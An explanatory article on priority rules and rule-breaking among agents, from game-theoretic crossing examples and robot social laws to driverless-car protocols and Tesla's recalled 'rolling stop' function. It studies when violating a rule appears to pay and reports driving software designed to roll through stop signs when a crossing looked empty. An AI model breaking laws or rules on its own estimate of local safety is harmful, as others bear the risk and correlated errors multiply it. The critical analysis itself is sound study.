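# How AI agents follow and break the rules for sharing a resource

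## Shared resources, priority rules and the reasons to break them

A shared resource is anything that several users need but that cannot serve them all at once, such as a one-lane bridge, a tennis court or the only bathroom in a flat. People usually handle this with a rule about who goes first. The same problem now arises among machines when driverless cars reach the same junction, warehouse robots reach the same aisle, or programs that write code send jobs to the same server. The designers of these systems have to choose a rule and account for cases in which a machine breaks it.

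In computer science, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Programmers of older agents wrote out the beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues note in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). A language-model agent's decisions come instead from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a prompt. The agent's behaviour depends on that training and on its instructions, memory and tools, and nobody can easily inspect the model's inner workings. A programmer can write a rule such as "yield to the right" into an older agent's code, but a language-model agent more often gets the rule as a sentence in its instructions, and may not get it at all.

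### Norms, violations and penalties

A norm is a rule that permits or forbids actions and that an agent is physically able to break. For example, "no phone calls in the quiet carriage" is a norm, whereas the carriage wall is a physical limit that passengers cannot choose to ignore.

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) distinguishes norms from conventions with the example of keeping right on a pavement. As a convention, this needs no enforcement, because anyone who walks on the left of a crowded pavement bumps into people. Once people also regard keeping right as good behaviour, it has become a norm, and some of them will do it even at night in an empty street, where there is nobody to bump into.

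A priority rule is a norm that settles which agent uses a resource first when several want it, as numbered tickets do at a bakery counter. Right-of-way is the priority that a traffic rule gives one road user over another. At a roundabout, the car already circling goes before the car at the entry. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right-of-Way* defines the term more narrowly than everyday usage does, limiting it to cases where two road users approach in a way that risks a collision unless one lets the other go first. A car alone at a junction therefore has right-of-way over nobody, though its driver must still stop at a red light.

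A violation is an action that the norm forbids, whether or not it does harm, such as driving through a red light at an empty junction. In *Red light running*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, Hu counts every vehicle that enters after the light has turned red, with no mention of cross traffic.

One of the two main ways designers deal with violations is the sanction, a penalty that follows a violation, such as a library's fine for a late book. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also counts rewards as sanctions, but its worked example is a fine. An agent called alice has three seconds to finish a task. If it misses the deadline and no emergency excuses it, the program creates a fine. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to collect the money, and the penalty for failing is removal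 from the system. The example shows that a sanction needs somebody to notice the violation and somebody to act on it, and either can fail.

The alternative is regimentation, or building the system so that no agent can carry out the forbidden action. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a school that puts a barrier around the spot where parents must not park. *Governing Governance* (2017) lists two drawbacks. Regimentation assumes that somebody can build the hard constraint, and it prevents agents from breaking the norm even when that is the right thing to do, as when a driver has to speed in an emergency.

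In practice, the distinction between a barrier and a warning can be unclear. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the American standard for road signs and signals, defines a gate as a device that obstructs road users to discourage them from going further. Some railway crossings also have exit gates to block drivers who would otherwise enter through the opposing lane. Some researchers have instead designed robot traffic rules so that every agent obeys them.

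### Delay, safety and compliance

Delay is the time agents lose by waiting. Safety concerns harm, which is commonly measured as expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Compliance is the share of occasions on which agents do what the norm requires. Delay, safety and compliance often do not improve together.

A well-designed traffic light, for example, reduces right-angle collisions, and in some layouts it also lets more cars through. But ADOT, Arizona's transport department, warns that signals almost always increase the total delay at an intersection. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's manual for road engineers, lists the possible results of putting a light where traffic does not justify one: excessive delay, excessive disobedience, drivers diverting to worse routes, and significantly more collisions, especially rear-end ones. An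 unnecessary light can therefore make all three measures worse at once, even though engineers presumably installed it for safety.

Better compliance can also make some crashes more likely. Hu cites an evaluation of red-light cameras in seven American cities in which right-angle crashes fell by 25 per cent while rear-end crashes rose by 15 per cent. Drivers who brake suddenly at a light risk being hit from behind. The evaluation still put the net benefit at more than $18.5 million across the seven communities, since rear-end crashes tend to be much less severe.

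Designers can sometimes increase compliance by making a rule easier to follow, as well as by penalising violations. In Philadelphia, engineers first lengthened the yellow light by about a second, and red-light violations fell by 36 per cent. Cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96 per cent, to under 3 per cent of the original number.

### Two agents at a one-lane crossing

An invented example shows the value of a priority rule. Agents A and B reach a one-lane crossing from opposite ends at the same moment. Each can enter or wait, and an agent that waits loses 4 seconds. If both enter, they collide, and each loses the equivalent of 1,000 seconds.

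| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 4, B loses 0 |
| **A enters** | A loses 0, B loses 4 | A loses 1,000, B loses 1,000 |

Game theorists know this as a version of the game of chicken, which Puelma Touzel (2026) illustrates with two cars at an intersection in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. The two obvious equilibria are for car A to enter while car B waits, and for B to enter while A waits. The driving game in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) has these two and a third, in which each driver chooses at random.

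Without a rule, the natural prediction is that each agent decides at random whether to enter, because nothing about the situation marks out either one as the agent that should go. This would be the case for two copies of the same software. Suppose B enters with probability *q*. A then loses 1,000*q* seconds on average by entering and 4 seconds by waiting. These losses are equal when *q* is 0.004, and only then is A indifferent between the two. If B entered less often, A should always enter; if B entered more often, A should always wait. The same reasoning applies to B.

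So both agents enter in 0.004 × 0.004 of meetings, or 16 in a million. Each agent loses 4 seconds on average, so together they lose 8. Hardly any of that loss comes from collisions. In 99.2 per cent of meetings, both agents wait.

If a priority rule lets the agent from the north go first, A enters from the north while B waits. They never collide, and together they lose 4 seconds. Neither has a reason to break the rule, since A loses no time by going first and B would lose 1,000 seconds instead of 4 if it entered.

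The rule halves the loss but puts all of it on B, whereas a traffic light can split it between the two agents. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a light that picks at random, with equal odds, between "A goes, B stops" and "B goes, A stops", so each agent waits half the time. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent receives a signal that suggests an action, and none gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs. Two agents choosing at random independently could not produce this pattern, because sometimes both would go.

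The table makes the optimistic assumption that a double wait delays each agent by 4 seconds and then ends. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, points out that two drivers who both slow down still have to settle who goes first when they reach the crossroads. Suppose that after a double wait the agents have to try again under the same conditions, and let *V* be each agent's average loss in seconds. An agent that enters loses 1,000*q* on average. An agent that waits loses 4 seconds plus, with probability 1 − *q*, another round worth *V*. Setting both equal to *V* gives *q*² = 0.004, so *q* is about 0.063. The agents take the risk of entering more often because waiting can now lead to another round. Each agent loses 63 seconds on average, and roughly 3 meetings in 100 end in a collision. With the priority rule, the loss is still 4 seconds in total.

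### When breaking the rule pays

In that meeting B knew that A was there. Real crossings are often empty, and a stop sign or a red light requires a wait anyway. Say the rule obliges B to wait for a delay *d* whether or not anyone is coming, and B estimates that another agent is present with probability *r*. That agent would have priority, so if it is present it enters. Call the collision loss *L*. Entering costs B *r* × *L* on average and waiting costs *d*, so violation pays when

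*r* < *d*/*L*

With a delay of 4 seconds and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.004, or one chance in 250. This is the same as before because B still weighs the same delay against the same loss, although it is now uncertain whether the other agent is there instead of what that agent would do.

A violation is locally safe when, from what the agent can observe at that moment, the chance of meeting someone is so small that waiting looks like the worse option. One example is Tesla's rolling stop, which the software permitted when the crossing looked empty. Someone may still be in the crossing. At *r* = 0.003, a violation saves B one second on average, but a million such violations produce 3,000 collisions.

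The threshold rises with the delay. If the wait grows from 4 seconds to 40, violation is worthwhile at any risk below one in 25. This fits the Caltrans list, which puts excessive delay next to excessive disobedience. Puelma Touzel reaches a related result for signals. If a light shows "stop" to both sides very often, an agent that sees "stop" can infer that the other has probably stopped too, and past a certain point following the signal is no longer rational. The stronger the temptation to go, the sooner that point comes. With the figures for the crossing above, and a light that never shows "go" to both agents, that point comes when the light stops both in 99.2 per cent of meetings. An agent that sees "stop" then faces a 0.004 chance that the other has "go", which is the same as the threshold for the 4-second wait.

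Sanctions, by contrast, discourage violations. Yan and colleagues describe agents that weigh the expected value of complying against that of violating, including the chance of being caught. At the crossing, if one violation in 50 is detected, a fine equivalent to 100 seconds adds an expected loss of 2 seconds to entering and halves the threshold to 0.002. If one in ten is detected, the added loss is 10 seconds, and complying is always better, even when the crossing is certainly empty.

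People seem to reason at least partly case by case. In a 2023 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which Hu cites, 81 per cent of drivers called it very or extremely dangerous to run a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. Yet 27 per cent said they had done it in the past 30 days. Those drivers may have thought their own case was an exception, or they may just have been in a hurry.

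### What the threshold leaves out

*L* is B's own loss. A, which did nothing wrong, also loses 1,000 seconds in the collision. If B counted both losses, the threshold would fall to 0.002. Between 0.002 and 0.004, B gains time on average, but A loses more than B gains. On real roads, other people bear a large share of the harm. Hu reports that 1,086 people died in American red-light-running crashes in 2023, and half of them were pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles hit by the red-light runners.

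The formula also treats each decision as independent, but agents that run the same software make the same mistakes. A collision often takes two failures: B enters when it should not, and A fails to notice in time to brake. Suppose each agent misses the other in 1 per cent of meetings. If the misses are independent, both agents fail in one meeting in 10,000. If the misses always coincide, because both agents have the same camera and low sun blinds it, both fail in one in 100. An agent can't detect this shared risk from its own estimate of *r*, because the flaw that causes the miss also hides it. In a fleet, the flaw affects every car at every crossing with low sun, rather than just one car, as with a careless driver.

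Breaking priority rules also makes agents less predictable. A priority rule saves time because the agent with priority can go without checking whether the other will wait. Fung's *Right Priority* gives the example of Belgium, where drivers must yield to cars from the right, except that a car from the right loses its priority if its driver hesitates. Drivers disagree about what counts as hesitating, and Fung blames the misunderstandings for many crashes. The article comes from an economics website and is not a crash study, so it is weak evidence about Belgium, but the same effect follows from the numbers in the crossing example. If agents that should yield enter anyway in more than one in 250 of their meetings with A, A loses more than 4 seconds on average by entering, so it does better to stop despite its priority. It then loses 4 seconds at every such meeting, including those where the other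 agent would have yielded.

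## Robot traffic rules designed so that every agent obeys

A designer who controls how robots are built can forbid some actions before any robot moves and rely on every robot to obey. In *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) give a general model of such bans, which they call social laws. Their longer paper, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), also works out traffic laws for mobile robots.

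The paper's motivating example is a plan to put about 100 robots into a Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. No programmer could foresee every encounter between robots. Without restrictions, the robots would have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A rule such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents all head-on collisions without negotiation or a controller, and leaves each programmer free to choose the route.

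### Traffic laws on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz model the building as a grid of *n* × *n* cells, like the aisles of a warehouse, with fewer than *n* robots on it. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same time. A move normally takes one unit of time, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units, where *c* is greater than 1.

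The first law is for robots that cannot sense each other. They all move constantly along one fixed, snaking loop that passes through every cell. They never collide because they move at the same speed in the same direction. But on a 100 × 100 grid, a robot whose goal is the cell directly behind it has to make 9,999 moves to get there.

Robots that can detect others in adjacent cells can do better, although the obvious rule of yielding to the robot on the right fails. If four robots reach a crossroads from four sides, all four wait forever, which computer scientists call a deadlock.

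The second law avoids it by dividing the grid into square blocks, with one-way streets between them. At a junction of these streets, the first robot to arrive goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A robot may change direction only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its goal. There it follows a set row, stops, and waits for slightly more than 2*n* time units, so that robots ahead of it can finish. It then crosses the block in exactly the same number of steps as every other robot, so a later robot never catches up with an earlier one.

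A robot that would need *t* time units to reach its goal alone on an *n* × *n* grid needs about *t* + 2*n* under this law, plus a term that matters less as the grid grows. If we ignore that term, the law adds 200 time units to every trip on the 100 × 100 grid, however short. A trip that would take 100 time units alone takes 300, which is three times as long, and one that would take 10 takes 210, which is 21 times as long.

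The wait saves energy because a robot can switch off its engine. A third law removes the wait, so trips take about *c* × *t*. With *c* at 1.5, the 100-step trip takes about 150 time units. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate easily may be worth more than an elaborate communication system.

These results require the number of robots to be small compared with the length of the grid's side. For more crowded grids, another law sends all robots around one large circuit, with some choice of path along the way. A robot can then reach any single goal in at most 4*n* time units, but it may need several laps to reach several goals.

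### What makes a law useful

In the general model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), which forbids the action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* is true. A social law is a set of such constraints, with at most one for each action. A plan assigns an action to every state, and it is legal if it never picks an action that the law forbids there. The designer also chooses a set *F* of focal states, such as the loading bays that every robot must be able to travel between. The law is useful if it meets this condition:

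For any two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ in *F*, there is a legal plan such that every execution of the plan from *s*₁ passes through *s*₂.

The result of a robot's move depends on what the others do, so one plan can unfold in many ways. The plan must get the robot from *s*₁ to *s*₂ in every one of them, as long as the others obey the law. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but fail this test, because no robot could leave *s*₁. Having no law may also fail, because another robot could always get in the way. Each added constraint makes the other robots more predictable but also limits the robot's own options.

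Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. This matters less than it would for route planning, because the designer solves the problem only once, before the robots start.

The problem becomes tractable under some restrictions, for example when each state has few possible moves, the number of focal states is fixed, and any two focal states are connected by a short plan that always passes through the same sequence of states. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful laws for robots on a grid with obstacles, as long as no single blocked cell can cut the grid in two.

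When several useful laws exist, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes that the designer choose the one with the fewest constraints, because it leaves an agent the most room to adapt when its goals or abilities change.

### Precedence among cars that cannot stop at once

Robots on the grid can stop between one cell and the next, but a car at speed needs several time steps. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a protocol for driverless cars that takes this into account. Their road network is also a grid, with lanes and traffic lights. In each time step the cars go through the following procedure:

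1. The cars take turns in an order that follows from their positions. Among cars in lanes that run the same way, a car further ahead chooses before those behind it, and cars that are level have equal precedence. Cars on different roads have no order between them.
2. Each car selects the action it would like to take, using a ranked list of ten requirements.
3. It checks for conflicts with nearby cars, whose intentions it can read. Two actions conflict if the cars would occupy the same cells, or if the one behind would be left without enough room to brake to a stop.
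4. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to each conflicting car that is level with it or behind it. It may not send one if the other car could not make enough room even by braking as hard as possible.
5. Among the cars linked by requests, the one with the most tokens wins. A car gains a token in each time step in which it makes no progress and loses them all when it moves forward. Identity numbers settle ties.
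6. The winner changes lanes if this is safe. A car that received a request and lost must brake as hard as it can. Other cars that cannot carry out their intended action go straight on or brake.

For example, two cars may be side by side, the left one with three tokens and the right one with one. If the left car requests to move into the space that the right car is about to use, it wins and the right car brakes. If the token counts were reversed, the left car would have to stay in its lane. Tokens therefore shift priority towards whichever car has been stuck the longest.

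The safety proof relies on a backup plan for every car, which is to brake at full force until it stops. It assumes that at the start every car could do this without hitting anything. The protocol allows a car to take an action only if the action causes no collision now and leaves every car's backup plan safe. So every car can still stop safely at the next time step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

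Cai and colleagues list eleven assumptions for the proof, including that traffic lights control every intersection. The lights must also be timed so that cars obeying them cannot collide, so the protocol itself does not solve the problem of crossing traffic. They also assume that messages never fail, roads have at most two lanes in each direction, no obstacle stands on a drivable cell, and the cars' sensors are perfect. The model has no pedestrians or cyclists.

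Safety alone is easy to achieve, since cars that never move never collide. The paper therefore also gives a progress guarantee, a proof that every agent eventually gets its turn, or in this case reaches its destination. Computer scientists also call this liveness. The guarantee holds only in sparse traffic. If *M* is the number of cells in the smallest loop of road, not counting intersections, the number of cars *N* must satisfy

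*N* < *M* − 1

If the smallest loop has 40 cells, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars on the whole network, however many blocks it has, because all the cars might end up in that loop, each waiting for the car in front.

The condition is deliberately cautious, and in simulation the protocol worked with more cars than the condition allows. Cai and colleagues ran 100 trials of 250 time steps on each of three maps and saw no collisions or deadlocks. By the end, an average of 77 per cent of the cars had reached their destinations on a straight road, 36 per cent on a small grid of city blocks and 43 per cent on a large one. New cars kept appearing throughout, so some of those that hadn't arrived had started late. The figures don't show how much of the remaining delay the protocol caused.

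### Reserving space at an intersection

A red light stops a car even when its path through the intersection is clear. In 2004 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with a booking system, in which no car may enter the intersection without a reservation. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and direction to a computer that manages the intersection. The computer divides the intersection into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile on the path is free when the car would need it, the computer grants a reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and sends another request.

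Cars from different directions can then pass through the junction within moments of each other. On Dresner and Stone's measure of delay, which compares a car's travel time with that of an unobstructed trip, the system performed two to three hundred times better than traffic lights in their simulator. Part of this ratio probably comes from dividing by a number close to zero, since a car with a reservation may hardly have to slow down. Each driver saves at most the time now lost at the light. The saving also depends on cars keeping to their reservations, because the gaps between cars leave little room for one that arrives late or without a reservation.

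### Going first without making anyone slow down

Cars can also negotiate right-of-way among themselves. In *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019) start from ordinary right-of-way and let a vehicle request an exception. For example, a car that wants to turn left across oncoming traffic uses a table for its lane to see which directions have priority over that manoeuvre, and gets a list of the vehicles concerned from an online service. It sends each of them a request and may turn only once all the relevant ones have granted it.

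A vehicle that receives a request estimates when it and the requesting vehicle will each enter and leave the intersection. It widens both intervals to allow for error and refuses if they overlap. In the simulations, it moved each start earlier and each end later by a quarter of the time from now. For example, if the turning car making the request should be in the intersection from 2 to 5 seconds from now, its widened interval runs from 1.5 to 6.25 seconds. An oncoming car that should arrive in 8 seconds refuses, because its widened interval begins at 6 seconds. If it should arrive in 9 seconds, its widened interval begins at 6.75 seconds, and it can grant the request if it has not already granted another.

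In an earlier version of the protocol, a car's permission to turn expired after a set time. If the car stalled halfway, the timer could run out and another car could receive permission to drive into the same space. Casimiro and colleagues replaced the timer with a message that the turning car sends once it has left. If the message gets lost, the other vehicles can still work out from position data that the intersection is clear. Until then they must wait, even though the traffic rules originally gave them priority. The designers accept this extra delay to keep the intersection safe when something goes wrong.

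The proof covers safety even when messages are late or lost, but it covers progress only when messages arrive on time. It also assumes that every vehicle follows the protocol. The simulations covered only left turns across a priority lane, and their preliminary results showed fewer dangerous situations and collisions.

### A violation defined by its effect

Unlike running a red light, a priority violation as Casimiro and colleagues define it depends on what happens to another vehicle. It occurs when a lower-priority vehicle crosses first and causes the other vehicle's risk-estimation software to detect a need to slow down. Otherwise, the lower-priority vehicle may cross first. New Hampshire's definition of right-of-way similarly includes a condition about collision risk.

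This removes much pointless waiting, but it also makes compliance depend on a forecast, because nobody knows for certain when a car enters whether another will have to brake. A car that checks carefully can still commit a violation by misjudging, while one that enters without checking commits none if nothing is coming. Suppose a car ignores a stop sign 1,000 times at a crossing where the chance of meeting another car is 0.003. It commits 1,000 violations of a rule about the act but only about three of a rule about the effect, and any of those three may be a crash. An inspector trying to catch the habit early would have far less evidence under the second rule.

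Enforcement also needs different evidence, because a camera at the stop line can record an entry, but whether the other car needed to slow down depends on that car's speed, distance and software. The same turn could be a violation if the other car is programmed to brake readily, but legal if it isn't. If fines depended on the result, manufacturers would have some reason to make their software report risks readily when other cars cut in.

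The formal definition also has a gap. If low sun blinds the sensors of the car with priority, its software may detect no need to slow down, and then no violation has occurred under the definition, even if the two cars collide. The paper's informal description does count a collision as a violation, so this is probably an oversight in the wording. A workable rule would have to depend on whether the car with priority actually needed to brake, which somebody would have to establish afterwards.

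The protocol avoids some of these problems by requiring a car to get permission before it enters. The vehicle that could lose its priority makes the estimate. A car that enters without asking breaks the procedure whatever happens next, so in practice the protocol includes a rule about acts as well as one about effects.

### Why obey when everyone else does?

The laws and protocols so far assume that all agents comply. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a forbidden action has no outcome, so the model cannot represent a robot that breaks the law. The paper leaves open how vulnerable a society of robots would be to rogue members.

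Zlotkin and Rosenschein object in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* that obedience may not be stable, because an agent might do better by breaking the law when all the others obey. On the snaking loop, a robot whose goal is one cell behind it could reverse for a single step and save 9,998 steps. Even with 99 robots on the grid, the most the model allows, it would run into another one only about twice in a hundred attempts if they were spread at random. By the threshold for worthwhile violations, reversing is worthwhile on average unless a collision does more harm than about half a million extra steps. The robot can also predict where the others will be more easily when they reliably keep to the loop.

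The objection matters little in a warehouse where one company programs every robot and can make them all obey, but it matters a great deal in the Stanford building or on a public road, where different people build the agents and each wants their own agent to arrive early.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore look for rules that form a Nash equilibrium, and sometimes add a penalty for breaking a public commitment. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz addresses the objection for agents that compare actions by their worst possible result. He argues that an agent with a contract to deliver a certain number of tasks fits this description, because it cares about what it can guarantee.

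A stable social law for two such agents has to meet three conditions. First, each agent can guarantee itself at least the payoff the designer has set. Second, if the other agent obeys, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do. Third, all of an agent's permitted actions guarantee it the same payoff, so it has no reason to disregard any of them.

Tennenholtz shows that a law that permits several actions can be stable in cases where any rule prescribing a single action to each agent would be unstable. The table illustrates the logic of his proof with invented payoffs. The law permits actions A and B and forbids C and D, and the table shows an agent's payoff when the other agent obeys.

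| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (permitted) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** (permitted) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** (forbidden) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **D** (forbidden) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Letting one agent choose between A and B deters the other from breaking the law. If the law required the first agent to play A, the second could safely switch to D and get 2. If it required B, the second could get 2 by playing C. But when the first may play either, the forbidden actions C and D both risk a payoff of 0, so an agent that judges actions by their worst case stays with A or B.

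However, this depends heavily on how cautious the agents are. An agent that maximises its average payoff, and believes that the other plays A 60 per cent of the time, expects 1.2 from D and only 1 from obeying. Similarly, on the snaking loop, a robot that plans for the worst case won't reverse, because there might be something behind it, while one that goes by averages may well do so. Agents that estimate probabilities and weigh them against a delay, as many driverless cars do, are closer to the robot that goes by averages.

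Tennenholtz proves that some games have no stable law, and that finding a stable law is again NP-complete, although it becomes tractable if one of the agents has very few actions. Other researchers have asked how many agents can disobey before a set of rules stops working.

### When actions can go wrong

The early traffic laws also assume that a robot that tries to move north always succeeds. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, all agents move at the same time, and their actions succeed only with some probability. Agents collect rewards of different sizes instead of either reaching a goal or failing to.

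A law no longer has to guarantee success. Each agent first works out its best plan as if the others stayed passive, for instance by doing nothing. Let *E* be the average reward it would expect in that case. When all agents carry out these plans together, they may get in each other's way and lose some of the reward. A law is *α*-robust if every agent still receives at least *α* × *E*. At *α* = 1, no agent loses any reward because of the others, and at *α* = 0.7, each agent keeps at least 70 per cent of *E*.

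To calculate *α*, the method first finds all the best solo plans for each agent, since several may be equally good. For each agent, it then looks for the combination of these plans that leaves that agent worst off. The agent that keeps the smallest share of its solo reward determines *α* for the whole system.

The tests used two agents on a grid with two rows. When the agents had to swap diagonally opposite corners, robustness (*α*) was low even if every move succeeded, because each agent had many equally short routes and some pairs of routes collided. A law that made both agents move clockwise and change rows only at the last possible point raised *α* to 1. When moves could fail, no law in this test reached 1, because an agent could slip into the other's path.

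A robust law can still be a bad one. Suppose a very low speed limit lets every car keep all of its solo reward, but that reward is only 60. If a looser limit raises the solo reward to 100 and each car keeps 70 per cent of it, each car gets 70 and is better off.

Fernandez and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of the grid where fast moves could slip and slow moves always succeeded but carried twice the penalty. A law requiring slow movement helped when the agents passed each other in opposite lanes and fast moves were unreliable. Combined with the clockwise law, it helped on short grids but hurt on long ones, presumably because the penalty for moving slowly adds up with every cell. When the agents swapped corners without the clockwise law, moving slowly only added to the penalty because it didn't resolve their conflicting routes. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a law requiring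 agents to slow down only when another is nearby might do better.

The 2026 model still assumes that every agent obeys the law, and also assumes that each follows a best solo plan within it. It leaves for future work whether an agent would gain by breaking the law.

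## Tesla's rolling stop, a violation permitted when the crossing looked empty

Unlike the robots in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, real cars can break the law, and in October 2020 Tesla gave some of its cars a function designed to break a traffic law. At an American all-way stop, every road into the intersection has a stop sign, and every driver must stop completely before going on, even if nobody else is there. Tesla's "rolling stop" let a car go through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function was part of a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

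Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company's formal notice to the federal government, lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
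6. Visibility was sufficient during the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Software can determine a car's speed or a road's speed limit fairly reliably, but determining that a crossing is empty is harder. For the crossing, the conditions required only that the software had detected nobody relevant, and the report does not define "relevant".

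Drivers turned the function on by choosing a mode called "Assertive". Insurance Journal, an American trade publication, reported in 2022 that the function appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop. The function drew attention on social media, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began asking questions. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall all 53,822 cars with the software. Tesla disabled the function with an update over the internet, so owners did not have to take their cars anywhere. Waymo's later school-bus recall also changed only software.

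NHTSA considered the function a defect even though the software had worked as Tesla designed it. The agency said federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". Tesla accepted the label, at least formally. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the company states that it has decided that a safety defect exists.

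### Musk's defence

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He wrote that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians.

Musk has a reasonable case. A stop sign exists to prevent collisions, and a car that rolls through an empty crossing collides with nobody. It also doesn't violate anyone's priority, as Casimiro and colleagues define it for their negotiating cars, because nobody has to slow down. A car with cameras on all sides has less need to stop and look than a human driver, because it can watch every road at once instead of checking left and right in turn. The function was also restricted to slow roads, and the driver could still brake.

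The low speed also helps. A car at 5.6 mph covers 2.5 metres in a second. If the software takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, the car stops in less than 2 metres. At Musk's 2 mph it would stop in well under a metre, but the software permitted nearly three times that speed, at which the car has almost eight times as much energy.

Tesla also knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the function, which had been available for 15 months. That is some evidence in the function's favour, but its strength depends on how often the cars used it. According to Insurance Journal, only a few thousand cars had the test software at the end of September 2021, rising to nearly 60,000 in January 2022. Some of their drivers presumably never chose the Assertive mode.

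### What a fleet gains and loses

Tesla's report contains no figures for how much time the function saved or how often the software overlooked someone. The figures below are invented to show what Musk's claim depends on.

Suppose a fleet of cars reaches 300,000 empty-looking all-way stops a day and saves 3 seconds at each by rolling through. The fleet would save 250 vehicle-hours a day. If the check for other road users is wrong once in 100,000 times, cars would enter three times a day when someone is in the way or about to be.

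Most of these wrong entries would probably end with somebody braking or jumping back, and a few would end in a crash. Whether the violation is worthwhile depends on the average loss, which the table gives in seconds to allow comparison with the time saved.

| Average loss per wrong entry | Saved per day | Lost per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 250 hours | 50 minutes | gain of about 249 hours |
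| 300,000 seconds | 250 hours | 250 hours | no gain or loss |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 250 hours | 833 hours | loss of 583 hours |

The break-even point of 300,000 seconds, about three and a half days, follows from the threshold *d*/*L* for a single crossing, with a delay of 3 seconds and an error rate of one in 100,000. A larger fleet multiplies the gain or the loss but does not change the break-even point.

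An average loss of 300,000 seconds is plausible even for a car moving at walking pace or a little faster, because a single death can outweigh a great many near misses. Someone who dies with 40 years left loses about 1.26 billion seconds. The fleet needs almost four years to save that much time, so one such death every four years would cancel the gain, even if every other wrong entry were harmless. The car's low speed makes it unlikely to kill a pedestrian, but gives the people inside less protection if the car rolls into the path of a driver who has ignored the stop sign on the other road and is doing 30 mph.

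The calculation is unfair to Tesla in one respect. A car that stops completely can also overlook a cyclist and drive into the cyclist's path. The calculation should therefore count only the wrong entries that a full stop would have prevented. If those are half of the total, the break-even loss doubles to 600,000 seconds.

Even a long record without crashes would not show which row of the table is closest to the truth. Suppose Tesla's cars made 3 million rolling stops before the recall (again an invented number). If the true rate were one crash in 2 million rolling stops, there would be a 22 per cent chance of seeing no crashes. At 300,000 stops a day, the same rate would produce about 55 crashes a year. So Musk may have been right that the function had caused no harm so far, but a large fleet using it could still have caused a lot of harm.

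### Every car runs the same software

If the errors are independent, the fleet makes about three wrong entries on a typical day and rarely more than ten, but a bug in an update reaches every car at once.

Suppose instead that the check works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a faulty update makes it fail once in 100 times until engineers withdraw the update. The fleet has 3,000 wrong entries that day. The long-run average is still three a day, so if the losses simply add up, the table doesn't change.

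The company would learn less from experience if the errors came from faulty updates than if they were independent. With independent errors, 100 days of driving would produce about 300 wrong entries, enough for engineers to estimate the error rate well. With faulty updates, there is a 90 per cent chance that the engineers would see no errors in 100 days. They might then conclude that the check was close to perfect and extend the function to more cars.

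Errors can also cluster in one place. If a hedge hides the pavement at a crossing, every Tesla that passes may fail to see people standing there, and those who live nearby face that risk each day.

There is some evidence of this kind of clustering, although it concerns red lights and later versions of the software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that the problem may therefore be repeatable. NHTSA doesn't give the number of these incidents or their cause. A confusing intersection can also mislead human drivers repeatedly, so the case suggests a shared error but doesn't prove one.

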